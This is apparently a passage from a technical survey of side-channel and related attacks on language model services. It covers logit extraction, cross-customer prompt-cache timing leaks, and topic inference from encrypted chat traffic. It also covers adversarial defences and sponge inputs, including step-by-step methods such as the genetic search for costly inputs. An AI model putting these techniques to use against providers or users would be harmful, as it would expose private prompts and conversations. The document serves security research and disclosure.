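Neither of the 2024 attacks used adversarial examples. The prompts were short and could be random, and the models answered them correctly. The bias setting made the models return unlikely tokens, as it is designed to do.

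Neither team used a side channel. Carlini and colleagues assumed in their threat model that the API leaks nothing beyond what follows from the prompt and the reply, so the attacker cannot use timing, for example. In the criterion's notation, the hidden size is the secret S. The collected replies Y determine it, so no trace T could add anything, and I(S; T | X, Y) is zero. Both attacks were black-box in NIST's sense, yet the attacker learned part of the model's internals.

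Some would still call this a side channel, because OpenAI provided the log-probabilities to help developers, not to reveal the width of its models. The harm to the provider can be the same either way, and a security team that checks only timing and emissions would miss the leak. A broad definition would help the team remember to check the API's responses too.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use the term "side channel" in roughly this sense. The 2024 attacks revealed only the differences between logits. Using only the chosen tokens, Chen and Gong also recover the constant that can't be determined from probabilities, and therefore the logits themselves, through what they call a "numerical side channel".

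The method depends on rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers that a computer can store doubles at 32. Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28, or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities. The client adds 2 to the first logit and about 4.0000014 to the second, so without rounding the second token would win by about 0.0000014 with either pair. With 30 and 28, the sums reach 32, where the gap is wide enough that rounding removes the lead, and the first token can win the tie. With 29.875 and 27.875, the sums stay below 32, where the gap is narrower, so the lead remains and the second token wins.

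Chen and Gong tested this on servers they ran, using three common programs for serving language models. With a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 inputs on each program, in about 118 queries on average. Nobody has shown how many commercial services are vulnerable. The remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

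By the criterion used here, this leak isn't a side channel, because the client reads only the documented output. There is still a good case for calling it one, since the rounding belongs to the implementation, like the running time Kocher measured, and a computer with exact arithmetic would not leak the number. That argument doesn't extend to the attacks of 2024, which would work even better with exact arithmetic. The rank of the logits is a property of the function the model computes, whatever software or hardware runs it.

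The objection to the broad usage is that an unintended channel differs from an unintended inference. An unintended channel carries data the provider never chose to send, as with the electromagnetic measurements in the previous section and timings that reveal a model's architecture. An inference is unintended if the provider chose to send the data but did not foresee what a reader could work out from them. Vassilev and colleagues separate the routes to model extraction in a similar way.

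Providers can use the distinction to decide where to look for a remedy. OpenAI, like Google in the skiing case, had to look for one in its replies or its model, not its hardware. If every unintended disclosure counted as a side channel, the label would no longer help providers decide where to look.

Under the broad definition, the classification would also depend on the provider's intent. OpenAI has known since 2024 that customers can recover differences between logits from token choices alone, and it still documents the setting that allows this. If OpenAI has decided to accept that disclosure, it is no longer unintended, and the same queries and replies would no longer be a side-channel attack. Under the criterion, the classification depends only on what the provider documents and what the attacker observes, both of which an outsider can check.

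## Response times that reveal prompt caching in language model services

The time a language model API takes to reply can reveal whether the server has recently processed the same text for someone. This is possible because of prompt caching, in which a server stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way, so the reply arrives sooner. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed the APIs of 17 providers and detected caching at eight. At seven of the eight, unrelated customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle learn what another had sent.

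### How prompt caching changes the response time

A language model handles a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt and computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The second generates the reply one token at a time, using the keys and values of all earlier tokens. When the prompt is long, prefill accounts for much of the time to first token, the wait before the reply begins.

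In a chat model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 2,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. The server can store them after the first request and start processing the second at token 2,001. This saves a lot of computation in long conversations, where each new request repeats everything said so far, and in programs that put the same instructions before every question. It also saves customers money. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models.

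The match has to begin at the first token. In an example from Gu and colleagues, "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse work from "The quick brown fox jumps", but "A quick brown fox jumps" cannot. Real caches need longer matches. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that providers say they keep cached prompts for about five minutes to 24 hours.

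A request is a hit if its opening is already in the cache, and a miss otherwise. If all customers share the cache, a hit on a text the customer has never sent means that somebody else sent it recently. In the criterion's notation, the secret S is whether anyone else sent the text, Y is the model's reply and T is the time to first token. The words of the reply are the same either way, so the customer can infer S from T but not from Y. No adversarial example is involved, because the model answers every prompt as it should.

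### Telling hits from misses

Suppose response times follow a bell curve, with cache hits averaging 200 milliseconds and misses 260, and network delays and server load give both a standard deviation of 50. A customer who counts every reply faster than 230 milliseconds as a hit, and the rest as misses, will classify about 73% of replies correctly.

Repeating the measurement makes the difference much clearer. The average of 25 timings has a standard error of 50/√25 = 10 milliseconds, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 milliseconds. The gap of 60 milliseconds is about 4 standard errors. If caching made no difference, a gap that large in the expected direction would occur about once in 90,000 tries.

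An attacker who wants to know whether someone else sent a particular text can't easily repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts the text in the cache and later attempts may hit that copy. A single timing is weak evidence. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that anyone had sent the text, a reply in under 230 milliseconds raises it only to about 2.6%.

An auditor can avoid the problem by controlling both the account that fills the cache and the account that checks it, and by using a new text for every timing. Proving that a provider shares its cache is therefore much easier than using the cache to spy on someone.

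### The audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues built their prompts from 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so that nobody else could have sent the same text. They collected two sets of timings from each API:

- For misses, they sent a new random prompt and recorded the time to first token.
- For hits, one account played the victim and sent a random prompt, up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and they recorded its time to first token.

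They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order. If the provider doesn't cache prompts, both sets come from the same distribution. To check, they used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Here F_hit(t) is the share of hit timings no longer than t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for misses. In the invented example, the largest difference is at 230 milliseconds, when 73% of the hits but only 27% of the misses have arrived, so D is about 0.45. The test doesn't assume that the timings follow a bell curve. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a difference at least as large as the one they saw had a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching. With 250 timings of each kind, a D of at least 0.45 would have a probability of roughly 10⁻²² without caching.

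The researchers first tested whether an account could get cache hits on its own earlier prompts, then on those of a colleague in the same organisation, and finally on those of an unrelated customer. The table shows the widest cache sharing they detected in September and October 2024.

| Widest sharing detected | APIs |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (embedding model), Perplexity, Replicate |
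| Within one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | 13 APIs, including models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek |

The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which is good evidence that the method works. However, the method missed DeepSeek's caching. DeepSeek's replies reported how many tokens came from the cache, which confirmed that the researchers were getting hits, but the timings showed no significant difference. An API in the last row may therefore still have cached prompts.

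Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts but could not do so in practice. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token prevents everything after it from matching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), however, lists two attacks with reported success rates of at least 89%, using between 113 and 306 requests per token. Gu and colleagues had doubted that an earlier simulated attack threatened real services, since it ran without network delays and had to clear the cache between measurements.

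The researchers reported their findings to the eight providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding API. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since narrowed cache sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a smaller unit within it. After a security advisory about the leak, vLLM added an option to separate users' caches, but users still share one cache by default.

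### What the timings revealed about an OpenAI model

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that programs use to compare texts by meaning. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. Embedding models can be decoders, in which the computation for each token depends only on that token and those before it, or encoders, in which it depends on the whole text. When only the end of a prompt changes, a decoder can reuse its computation for the unchanged opening, but an encoder has to recompute every token.

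Gu and colleagues detected cache hits on text-embedding-3-small even when the two prompts had different endings. The embeddings differed, so the API wasn't returning a stored answer for a similar text. The researchers concluded from the response times that the model is a decoder, assuming that it is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Separate caches for each customer would not have prevented this inference, because a customer can run the test on their own prompts.

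When a reply came back fast, the numbers in its embedding also usually differed from the normal ones by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Gu and colleagues suspect that the server stored its cached values at lower precision. A customer can therefore detect a cache hit by comparing embeddings, without timing anything. By the criterion used here, this is not a side channel, because an embedding is documented output.

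### When the time difference is large enough to use

Pennas and colleagues ran models on their own servers to find out when response times distinguish cache hits from misses. The time gap between the two grows with the length of the shared opening, because the server skips more work, and with the size of the model, because each token takes more work. They found almost no gap with a model of half a billion parameters. Faster hardware also narrows the gap. Nvidia's H100 processor handles misses faster than the older A100, so a hit saves less time.

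Load also matters, because when many requests arrive at once, they wait in queues, and the waiting time hides the time saved by the cache. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a server shared with real users. He divided the gap between hit and miss times by their spread, which gives 1.2 in the invented example. On his server the figure was 0.78 with only the real users' traffic and 0.21 after he added two artificial clients. In paired tests, the cached request was faster 79% of the time before he added those clients and 63% after. Adding more clients had no clear additional effect, and his tests with SGLang, another serving program, were inconclusive.

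Abu Bakar concludes that tests on a quiet server overstate the risk on a busy one, but he does not claim that load is a defence. Sun and Xiao's results support his caution. A cache hit frees time on the server, so the requests waiting behind it finish earlier, and an attacker can time their own requests in that queue. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic at up to half of a server's capacity and tested whether texts of at least 256 tokens were cached. A single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98, meaning that it was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't.

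### Gateways that merge their customers

A provider that gives each organisation its own cache assumes that each organisation is a single trusted group. This isn't true of a gateway such as OpenRouter, which gives its customers access to many providers through one account. By default, OpenRouter forwards requests with its own credentials, so to a provider they all appear to come from one organisation.

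Fahey tested three providers in November and December 2025, using two accounts and random prompts of 4,096 tokens.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, default mode | OpenRouter with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Replies reported cached tokens at a 100% hit rate | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Timings differed (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
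| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of replies reported cached tokens | No sharing detected |

The OpenAI result is the weakest and falls below Fahey's threshold for detection, which required cached tokens in more than half of the replies. But even a few hits suggest some sharing, because two random prompts of this length would not match by accident. The likely cause is OpenRouter's shared credentials, not its routing, since the sharing disappeared when customers used their own keys. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report.

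### Defences and their cost in speed

The most direct defence is to give each customer a separate cache. A server can do this with a salt, a value it mixes into the label of each stored block. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how different salts give the same text different labels, so one customer's request never matches another's block.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found more overlap than that suggests, with reuse rates between users ranging from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts. Separate caches raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a median increase of about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model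 under moderate load. The slowdown evidently depends on the workload as well as the model.

A provider can instead keep a shared cache and delay every hit until it looks like a miss. Customers lose the faster replies, but the provider still saves computing time. Chu and colleagues point out that some misses are very slow, so the delays have to be long to make hits and misses indistinguishable. Sun and Xiao found a more basic problem, which is that delaying the reply to a hit does not delay the requests queued behind it, so they still finish early. An attacker who timed those requests had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 even when the hit looked exactly like a miss.

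Random delays have to be large to hide cache hits. *Governing the KV Cache* proposed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In the invented example, that would raise the spread from 50 to √(50² + 20²), or about 54 milliseconds, and lower the accuracy of a single guess only from 73% to 71%. Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response to cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server.

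Other designs share some of the cache. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, keeps new text private until a detector judges it harmless, which leaves customers exposed if the detector is wrong. CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, lets a second customer reuse a cached opening once without judging the content, then marks it so that other customers can't continue into the text beyond it. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches. CacheSolidarity doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, which they estimate would expose 3.24% of prompts on average. Sun and Xiao found that the marks also leak information, because a mark left by one customer changes how much of a later request the server can reuse.

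Mirage watches for an attacker trying many continuations of the same sensitive opening. By default, it lets one new continuation through at normal speed. If the same customer quickly tries another, it delays the whole reply to match a slow cache miss, while the processor moves on to other work. Yan and Zhang report that this made three published attacks little better than guessing. Those attacks try to reconstruct unknown text, which takes many guesses. Mirage offers less protection against someone who already has a complete text and wants to know whether anyone sent it, because the first attempt is not delayed. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but their finding about queued requests probably applies to it, because Mirage leaves the processor's schedule unchanged.

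Sun and Xiao also prove that any benefit a customer can notice from other people's cached text reveals information about that text. If nothing leaks, customers within the usual rate limits gain no speed from one another's prompts, and only the provider saves anything. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another, with gateways passing the group boundaries on to the provider.

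### Speculative decoding

Prompt caching mainly affects the wait for the first token, while speculative decoding affects the timing of later tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much quicker than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and drafting resumes from there.

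Predictable text therefore arrives faster. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts them all, generating 100 tokens takes 25 checks. If the large model rejects the first token of every draft and supplies its own, generating 100 tokens takes 100 checks.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) presented the first timing attacks on this and similar techniques, after its authors had warned OpenAI and Anthropic. *Speedbumps* (2026) also notes that accepting and rejecting drafts could create side channels. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies these leaks separately from cache timing. A cache hit depends on what somebody sent earlier, whereas the rhythm of a reply depends on the text of the current conversation. Customers can already read their own conversations, so for them the rhythm mainly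 reveals how the provider serves the model. Somebody watching another person's encrypted connection could use it to learn about the conversation.

### Black-box clients and documented caches

Yan and Zhang describe the attacker in *Mirage* as "an ordinary black-box API client" who can open accounts, send prompts and time every token of the replies, but can't inspect the server or read other people's prompts. The client is both a black-box attacker and a side-channel attacker, like the user who timed models A and B. The only equipment the client needs is a clock, whereas Coqueret and Sentieys had to hold a probe near the chip. Sun and Xiao assume an attacker who also knows how the provider has configured its serving software. This attacker starts out as grey-box, although Sun and Xiao note that a customer could learn the configuration by timing requests.

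Timing does not become documented output just because a provider states that it caches prompts. Customers then know that hits are faster, but they still have to learn from T whether a particular prompt was a hit, so I(S; T | X, Y) remains above zero. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation explicitly warns that customers may be able to observe timing differences, but customers can't learn the result of any one request from a general warning.

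A leak is no longer a side channel if it comes through documented output, such as a count of cached tokens in each reply. Fahey's second account sent prompts that began with the same 3,891 tokens as the first account's, and such a count could show that nearly all of them came from the cache. The counts may also be more reliable than timing. Through OpenRouter, Groq's token counts revealed the cache sharing, but the difference in its response times was not statistically significant. In a direct test with one account, Groq's cache hits took longer on average than its misses, at 0.77 seconds compared with 0.46.

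Providers sometimes report times as well. Gu and colleagues could read a time measured by the server in more than half of the APIs they tested, often from an undocumented field in the reply's headers. An undocumented field counts as part of T even though it arrives with the reply, but if the provider documents it, the same number becomes part of Y.

Delaying responses to cache hits achieves little if the reply still reports the number of cached tokens or the bill shows a discount for them. Sun and Xiao therefore say a defence must also hide usage figures and billing records, whereas Yan and Zhang leave token counts outside Mirage's scope. Separate caches address both the timing and the token counts. DeepSeek told customers how many tokens came from the cache, but it kept a separate cache for each user, so in Gu and colleagues' tests the counts revealed nothing about anyone else's prompts.

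## Inferring the topic of an encrypted chat from packet sizes and timing

Someone watching a user's internet connection may be able to tell what the user is asking a chatbot about, even though the connection is encrypted. The observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to pick out chats about whether money laundering is legal, using only the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. The classifiers did better than chance on all 28 commercial models tested.

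This is a side-channel attack and involves no adversarial example. The observer sends nothing to the model during the user's chat and causes no error. The secret S is the topic, and the trace T is the sequence of packet sizes and times. The criterion is what T reveals about S beyond the prompt X and the reply Y, but this observer sees neither X nor Y, so the test is whether I(S; T) > 0.

### What encryption leaves visible

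Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of each message but not its length. With the ciphers in common use,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. A ten-letter word therefore makes a message five bytes longer than a five-letter word does. McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in TLS, which was never meant to hide sizes. Some other ciphers round every message up to a multiple of, say, 16 bytes, which would hide many of the differences between words.

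The intervals between packets also depend on the text, especially with speculative decoding, where predictable passages arrive faster. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes the results of an attack on four versions of that technique. The observer tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model generated text with little randomness, the observer was right more than 75% of the time for every version. With more randomness, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for guessing.

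### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already used packet sizes to reconstruct the text of replies in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). At the time, ChatGPT's website resent the whole reply so far with each new token, so an observer could find each token's length by subtracting the size of one message from the size of the next. The table shows this for a short sentence, assuming 100 bytes of fixed overhead. Most tokens include the space before the word.

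| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message size | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |
| Token length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Token lengths alone leave too many possible sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun, which has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. To narrow the possibilities, they trained two language models to translate token lengths into text. One reconstructed the first sentence of a reply, and the other reconstructed each later sentence using the previous guess as context. They trained both on GPT-4's replies, because chatbots have a recognisable style and repeat stock phrases. Tokens of length 1 are nearly always punctuation, so their positions showed roughly where sentences ended.

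On 10,000 test replies, the attack got the topic of the opening sentence right 54.5% of the time and reconstructed 28.9% of openings almost exactly. For whole replies, it got the topic right 38% of the time and reconstructed only about 0.3% exactly. The test for topic was lenient, requiring only a similarity score above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose by judgement. For example, a sentence about alcohol harming the liver counted as a success when the attack reconstructed it as one about alcohol harming sleep.

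Weiss and colleagues found 11 of 16 services vulnerable, including ChatGPT and Claude, and three more that might be. Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot were the exceptions. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token. A service can also hide the lengths of individual tokens by sending several at once. Whisper Leak doesn't need individual lengths, because it identifies a topic from the overall pattern of packet sizes and timing instead of recovering the words.

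### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one to the target model 100 times. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random to make every prompt different, so that prompt caching would not distort the timings. They kept 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

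An attacker would prepare in the same way, by opening an account with the service and recording their own traffic. Coqueret and Sentieys similarly profiled a copy of their board, but the chat attacker needs no equipment and no knowledge of the model's internals.

The researchers compared three kinds of classifier:

- LightGBM combines many small decision trees.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order.
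- DistilBERT is a small language model that already knows English. The researchers sorted the sizes and the intervals into 50 ranges each and taught the model a new "word" for every range.

The researchers scored each classifier by its precision, the share of flagged chats that are on the target topic, and its recall, the share of target chats that it flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall, so they used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Random guessing scores about the share of target chats in the test, which was a little under half.

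The table gives the best AUPRC for some of the models and the precision the researchers projected if only one chat in 10,000 were about the target topic.

| Model (provider) | Tokens per packet | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
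| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their results list only 13 at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%.

For most models, packet sizes revealed more about the topic than timing did. For Mistral Large, sizes alone scored 100% and timing alone at most 64.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 83.4% for timing and 78.5% for sizes. The researchers suggest that Google's and Amazon's models resisted the attack better because of their architecture or because they send more tokens at once. Grouping tokens can't explain the result for Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent about one token per packet, and Qwen2.5 Plus leaked badly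 even though it grouped its tokens.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose an observer watches a million chats, of which 100, or one in 10,000, are about the target topic. The classifier catches half of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. That gives 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 4.8% of the alarms are right. In general,

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

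where p is the share of chats on the topic, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. To make half the alarms right in this example, the observer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 ordinary chats.

For some models, the researchers projected a much higher precision than the invented figure of 4.8%. At 50% recall, eight of the 28 models had a projected precision of 100%, and the other 20 ranged from nearly zero to 10.5%. At 20% recall, 17 models reached 100%.

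The 100% figure means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. The test seems to have contained about 2,343 background chats, a fifth of the total, because a single false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% that appears repeatedly in the results. The invented classifier, with its false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would have about a one-in-ten chance of raising none in 2,343 chats. Its projected precision would then be 100%, although its true precision is 4.8%. Chance probably doesn't explain the results for all eight models, but a test of this size can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as one in 20,000.

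McDonald and Bar Or urge caution about these projections. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also says that the amount and variety of the data limit the projections. The Quora questions covered many subjects, so few can have been close to money laundering. Chats about tax fraud or banking rules might cause more false alarms.

A determined observer would probably do better. The researchers collected 121,111 chats with GPT-4o, and accuracy was still rising as they added training data. An observer can also follow one person over several chats. In the invented example, one alarm raises the chance that a user is asking about the topic from 0.01% to 4.8%. If the user returns to the topic and sets off a second alarm, the chance rises to about 96%, provided the classifier's errors in the two chats are independent. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat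 topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. OpenAI, and later Microsoft's Azure service, added a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed message and filled it with random text of varying length. Mistral added a similar field called "p".

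Random padding hides the length of each token better than it hides the length of a whole reply. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and 1,800 characters, and the provider adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each token. The padding is often longer than the token itself, so a single packet reveals little about its token. But the random amounts largely average out over the whole reply, so an observer who subtracts the expected 3,000 bytes of padding can estimate the reply's length to within about 92 bytes, or 5%. Padding also leaves the timing unchanged.

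The researchers tested padding and two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding false packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, but it makes the text appear in larger chunks. Adding false packets lets each token be sent immediately but doubles or triples the traffic. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at a fixed rate would protect users better than any of the three defenses, but it would use much more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

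Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, though it is judging its own product. The main experiment gives this view some support. The attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure, close to the 92.9% with padding, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. A classifier with more training data might do better. Users can protect themselves by turning off streaming where the service allows it, or by using a VPN on networks they don't trust.

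### Fooling the eavesdropper's classifier

The eavesdropper's classifier is a trained model, so adversarial examples can fool it too. The trace T of the protected system is also the input X of the eavesdropper's model. A defender can make small changes to the signal the system gives off so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered trace is then an adversarial example, made by the defender against the attacker's model.

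İnci, Eisenbarth and Sunar (2018), in *DeepCloak*, used a processor's hardware performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and cache misses. Programmers use these counters to find slow code, but a spy program can use them to work out what else is running. The researchers read five counters every 10 microseconds for 10 milliseconds, collecting 5,000 numbers per trace. From these numbers, a neural network could tell which of 20 ciphers was running with more than 99% accuracy.

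They then altered the recorded traces in ten ways, from random noise to the fast gradient sign method used on the panda. Nearly all the altered traces fooled the classifier. Seven of the ten methods changed a reading by less than 0.5% on average.

An eavesdropper can respond with adversarial training, which defeated 63% of the old alterations on average. The rate ranged from 4% to 99% depending on the method used to make the alterations, and was highest for the fast gradient sign method. But when İnci and colleagues computed new alterations against the retrained classifier, all ten methods worked again, mostly with slightly larger alterations.

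The defense therefore works only if the defender acts last and knows the eavesdropper's current classifier. The experiment gave the defender full access to the classifier, which a real eavesdropper would keep private. The researchers also altered recordings rather than a running system. They propose running a second program alongside the cipher to change the counts in real time. Such a program can raise a count by doing extra work but can't lower one, which would make some of the ten methods hard to use. İnci and colleagues expect the overhead to be small, but they did not measure it.

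In *FriendlyFoe*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2024) designed a defence that acts while the protected program is running. A small neural network, the Defender, uses the latest measurements to compute how to disturb the next ones. They trained the Defender against a classifier that was learning at the same time, and penalised the Defender for disturbances that were large or that a retrained classifier could overcome. They tested the method on two side channels.

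| | Memory delays | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| What the eavesdropper measures | How long their own memory accesses take while another core runs a cipher | The processor's power draw every 20 milliseconds |
| The secret | One bit of a key at a time | Which of ten programs is running |
| What the Defender does | Holds back some memory responses | Adds computation or idle time, or changes the processor's speed |
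| Eavesdropper's best accuracy after retraining | 53.7% for RSA and 60.3% for EdDSA, two public-key schemes (guessing gives 50%) | 16.9%, down from 91.7% with no defence (guessing gives 10%) |
| Cost | Other programs run 8.1% slower in single-threaded tests and 2.7% slower in multi-threaded ones | 69% more energy and 58% longer running times |

The slowdowns for the memory defence come from simulations. Delaying memory responses so that they all take the same time protected RSA about as well, but slowed other programs by 11.1% and 7.4%. The power defence has a high overhead, though the best earlier power defence used 89% more energy than an unprotected system, and the eavesdropper still reached 23.5% accuracy against it.

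Nam and colleagues let the eavesdropper adapt to the defence by training several kinds of classifier on signals from a finished Defender. This test is harder than DeepCloak's and shows whether a defence removes information or only misleads one classifier. A classifier that had learned what to look for could still identify the cipher from most of DeepCloak's altered traces. The Defender left much less information for any of the retrained classifiers to find.

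An eavesdropper who can repeat the measurement can still exploit the remaining leakage. If each reading of the same RSA key bit is 53.7% accurate and the errors are independent, a majority vote over about 1,000 readings would be right 99% of the time. For power draw, Nam and colleagues estimate that the eavesdropper would need about 110 runs to identify a program, compared with 30 under the earlier defence. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify a minimum level of protection, because that would require testing the Defender against every possible classifier.

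Nam and colleagues suggest that their method could also protect network traffic. With it, a chat provider could use a trained network to choose how much to pad or delay each packet, instead of choosing at random. They cite an earlier attempt to disguise web traffic with adversarial changes, in which attackers still picked the right website out of 100 in 38% to 42% of attempts.

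## Inputs that slow a model down and images that change when resized

Nam and colleagues' Defender used extra computation to hide what a processor was doing. An attacker can also force extra computation by sending a model an input that takes an unusual amount of work to process. Another attack exploits the code that shrinks a picture before the model receives it, so that the model gets a different picture from the one a person sees. Neither attack fits a simple split between attacks on the input and attacks on the implementation, because both arrive through the interface as text or pixels, as adversarial examples do, but depend on how the system is built or run.

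### Why some inputs cost more to process

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues coined the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. They kept the number of characters or pixels fixed, so any increase came from an input's content, not its size. They proposed two reasons why energy and time use vary between inputs.

One is the number of tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 characters, and a common English vocabulary splits it into four tokens. The misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" becomes seven tokens, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" becomes 16. A translation model also writes its output one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and each step depends on all the input tokens and the output so far. If the input has n tokens, the output has m, and handling one token at one step counts as one unit of work, the total is

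n·m + m(m + 1)/2

Processing four input tokens and generating four output tokens takes 26 units of work. Processing 16 and generating 40 takes 1,460 units, about 56 times as much, even though both inputs are 16 characters long.

The other reason is the number of zeros inside the network. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros therefore takes more energy to process on those chips.

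An attacker with the weights can estimate the cost of an input directly. Without them, the attacker can use a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding:

1. Start with a pool of random strings.
2. Send each one to the model and record the response time or the energy used.
3. Keep the most expensive tenth.
4. Make new strings by joining the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, then changing some words at random.
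5. Repeat from step 2 with the new pool.

### What the sponge examples cost

The table shows how much energy and time sponge examples took on a graphics processor, compared with ordinary text of the same length. Shumailov and colleagues had access to the models' weights in these tests.

| Model and task | Characters | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, judging grammar | 50 | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
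| RoBERTa, working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 26.6 times | 20.6 times |
| English-to-French translator (2014 data) | 15 | 4.3 times | 3.9 times |
| English-to-German translator (2018 data) | 15 | 30.8 times | 26.5 times |
| English-to-Russian translator (2019 data) | 15 | 26.4 times | 22.9 times |

Random strings also took 13.5 times as much energy as ordinary text on the pronoun task, so an attacker could do considerable damage without searching for harmful inputs.

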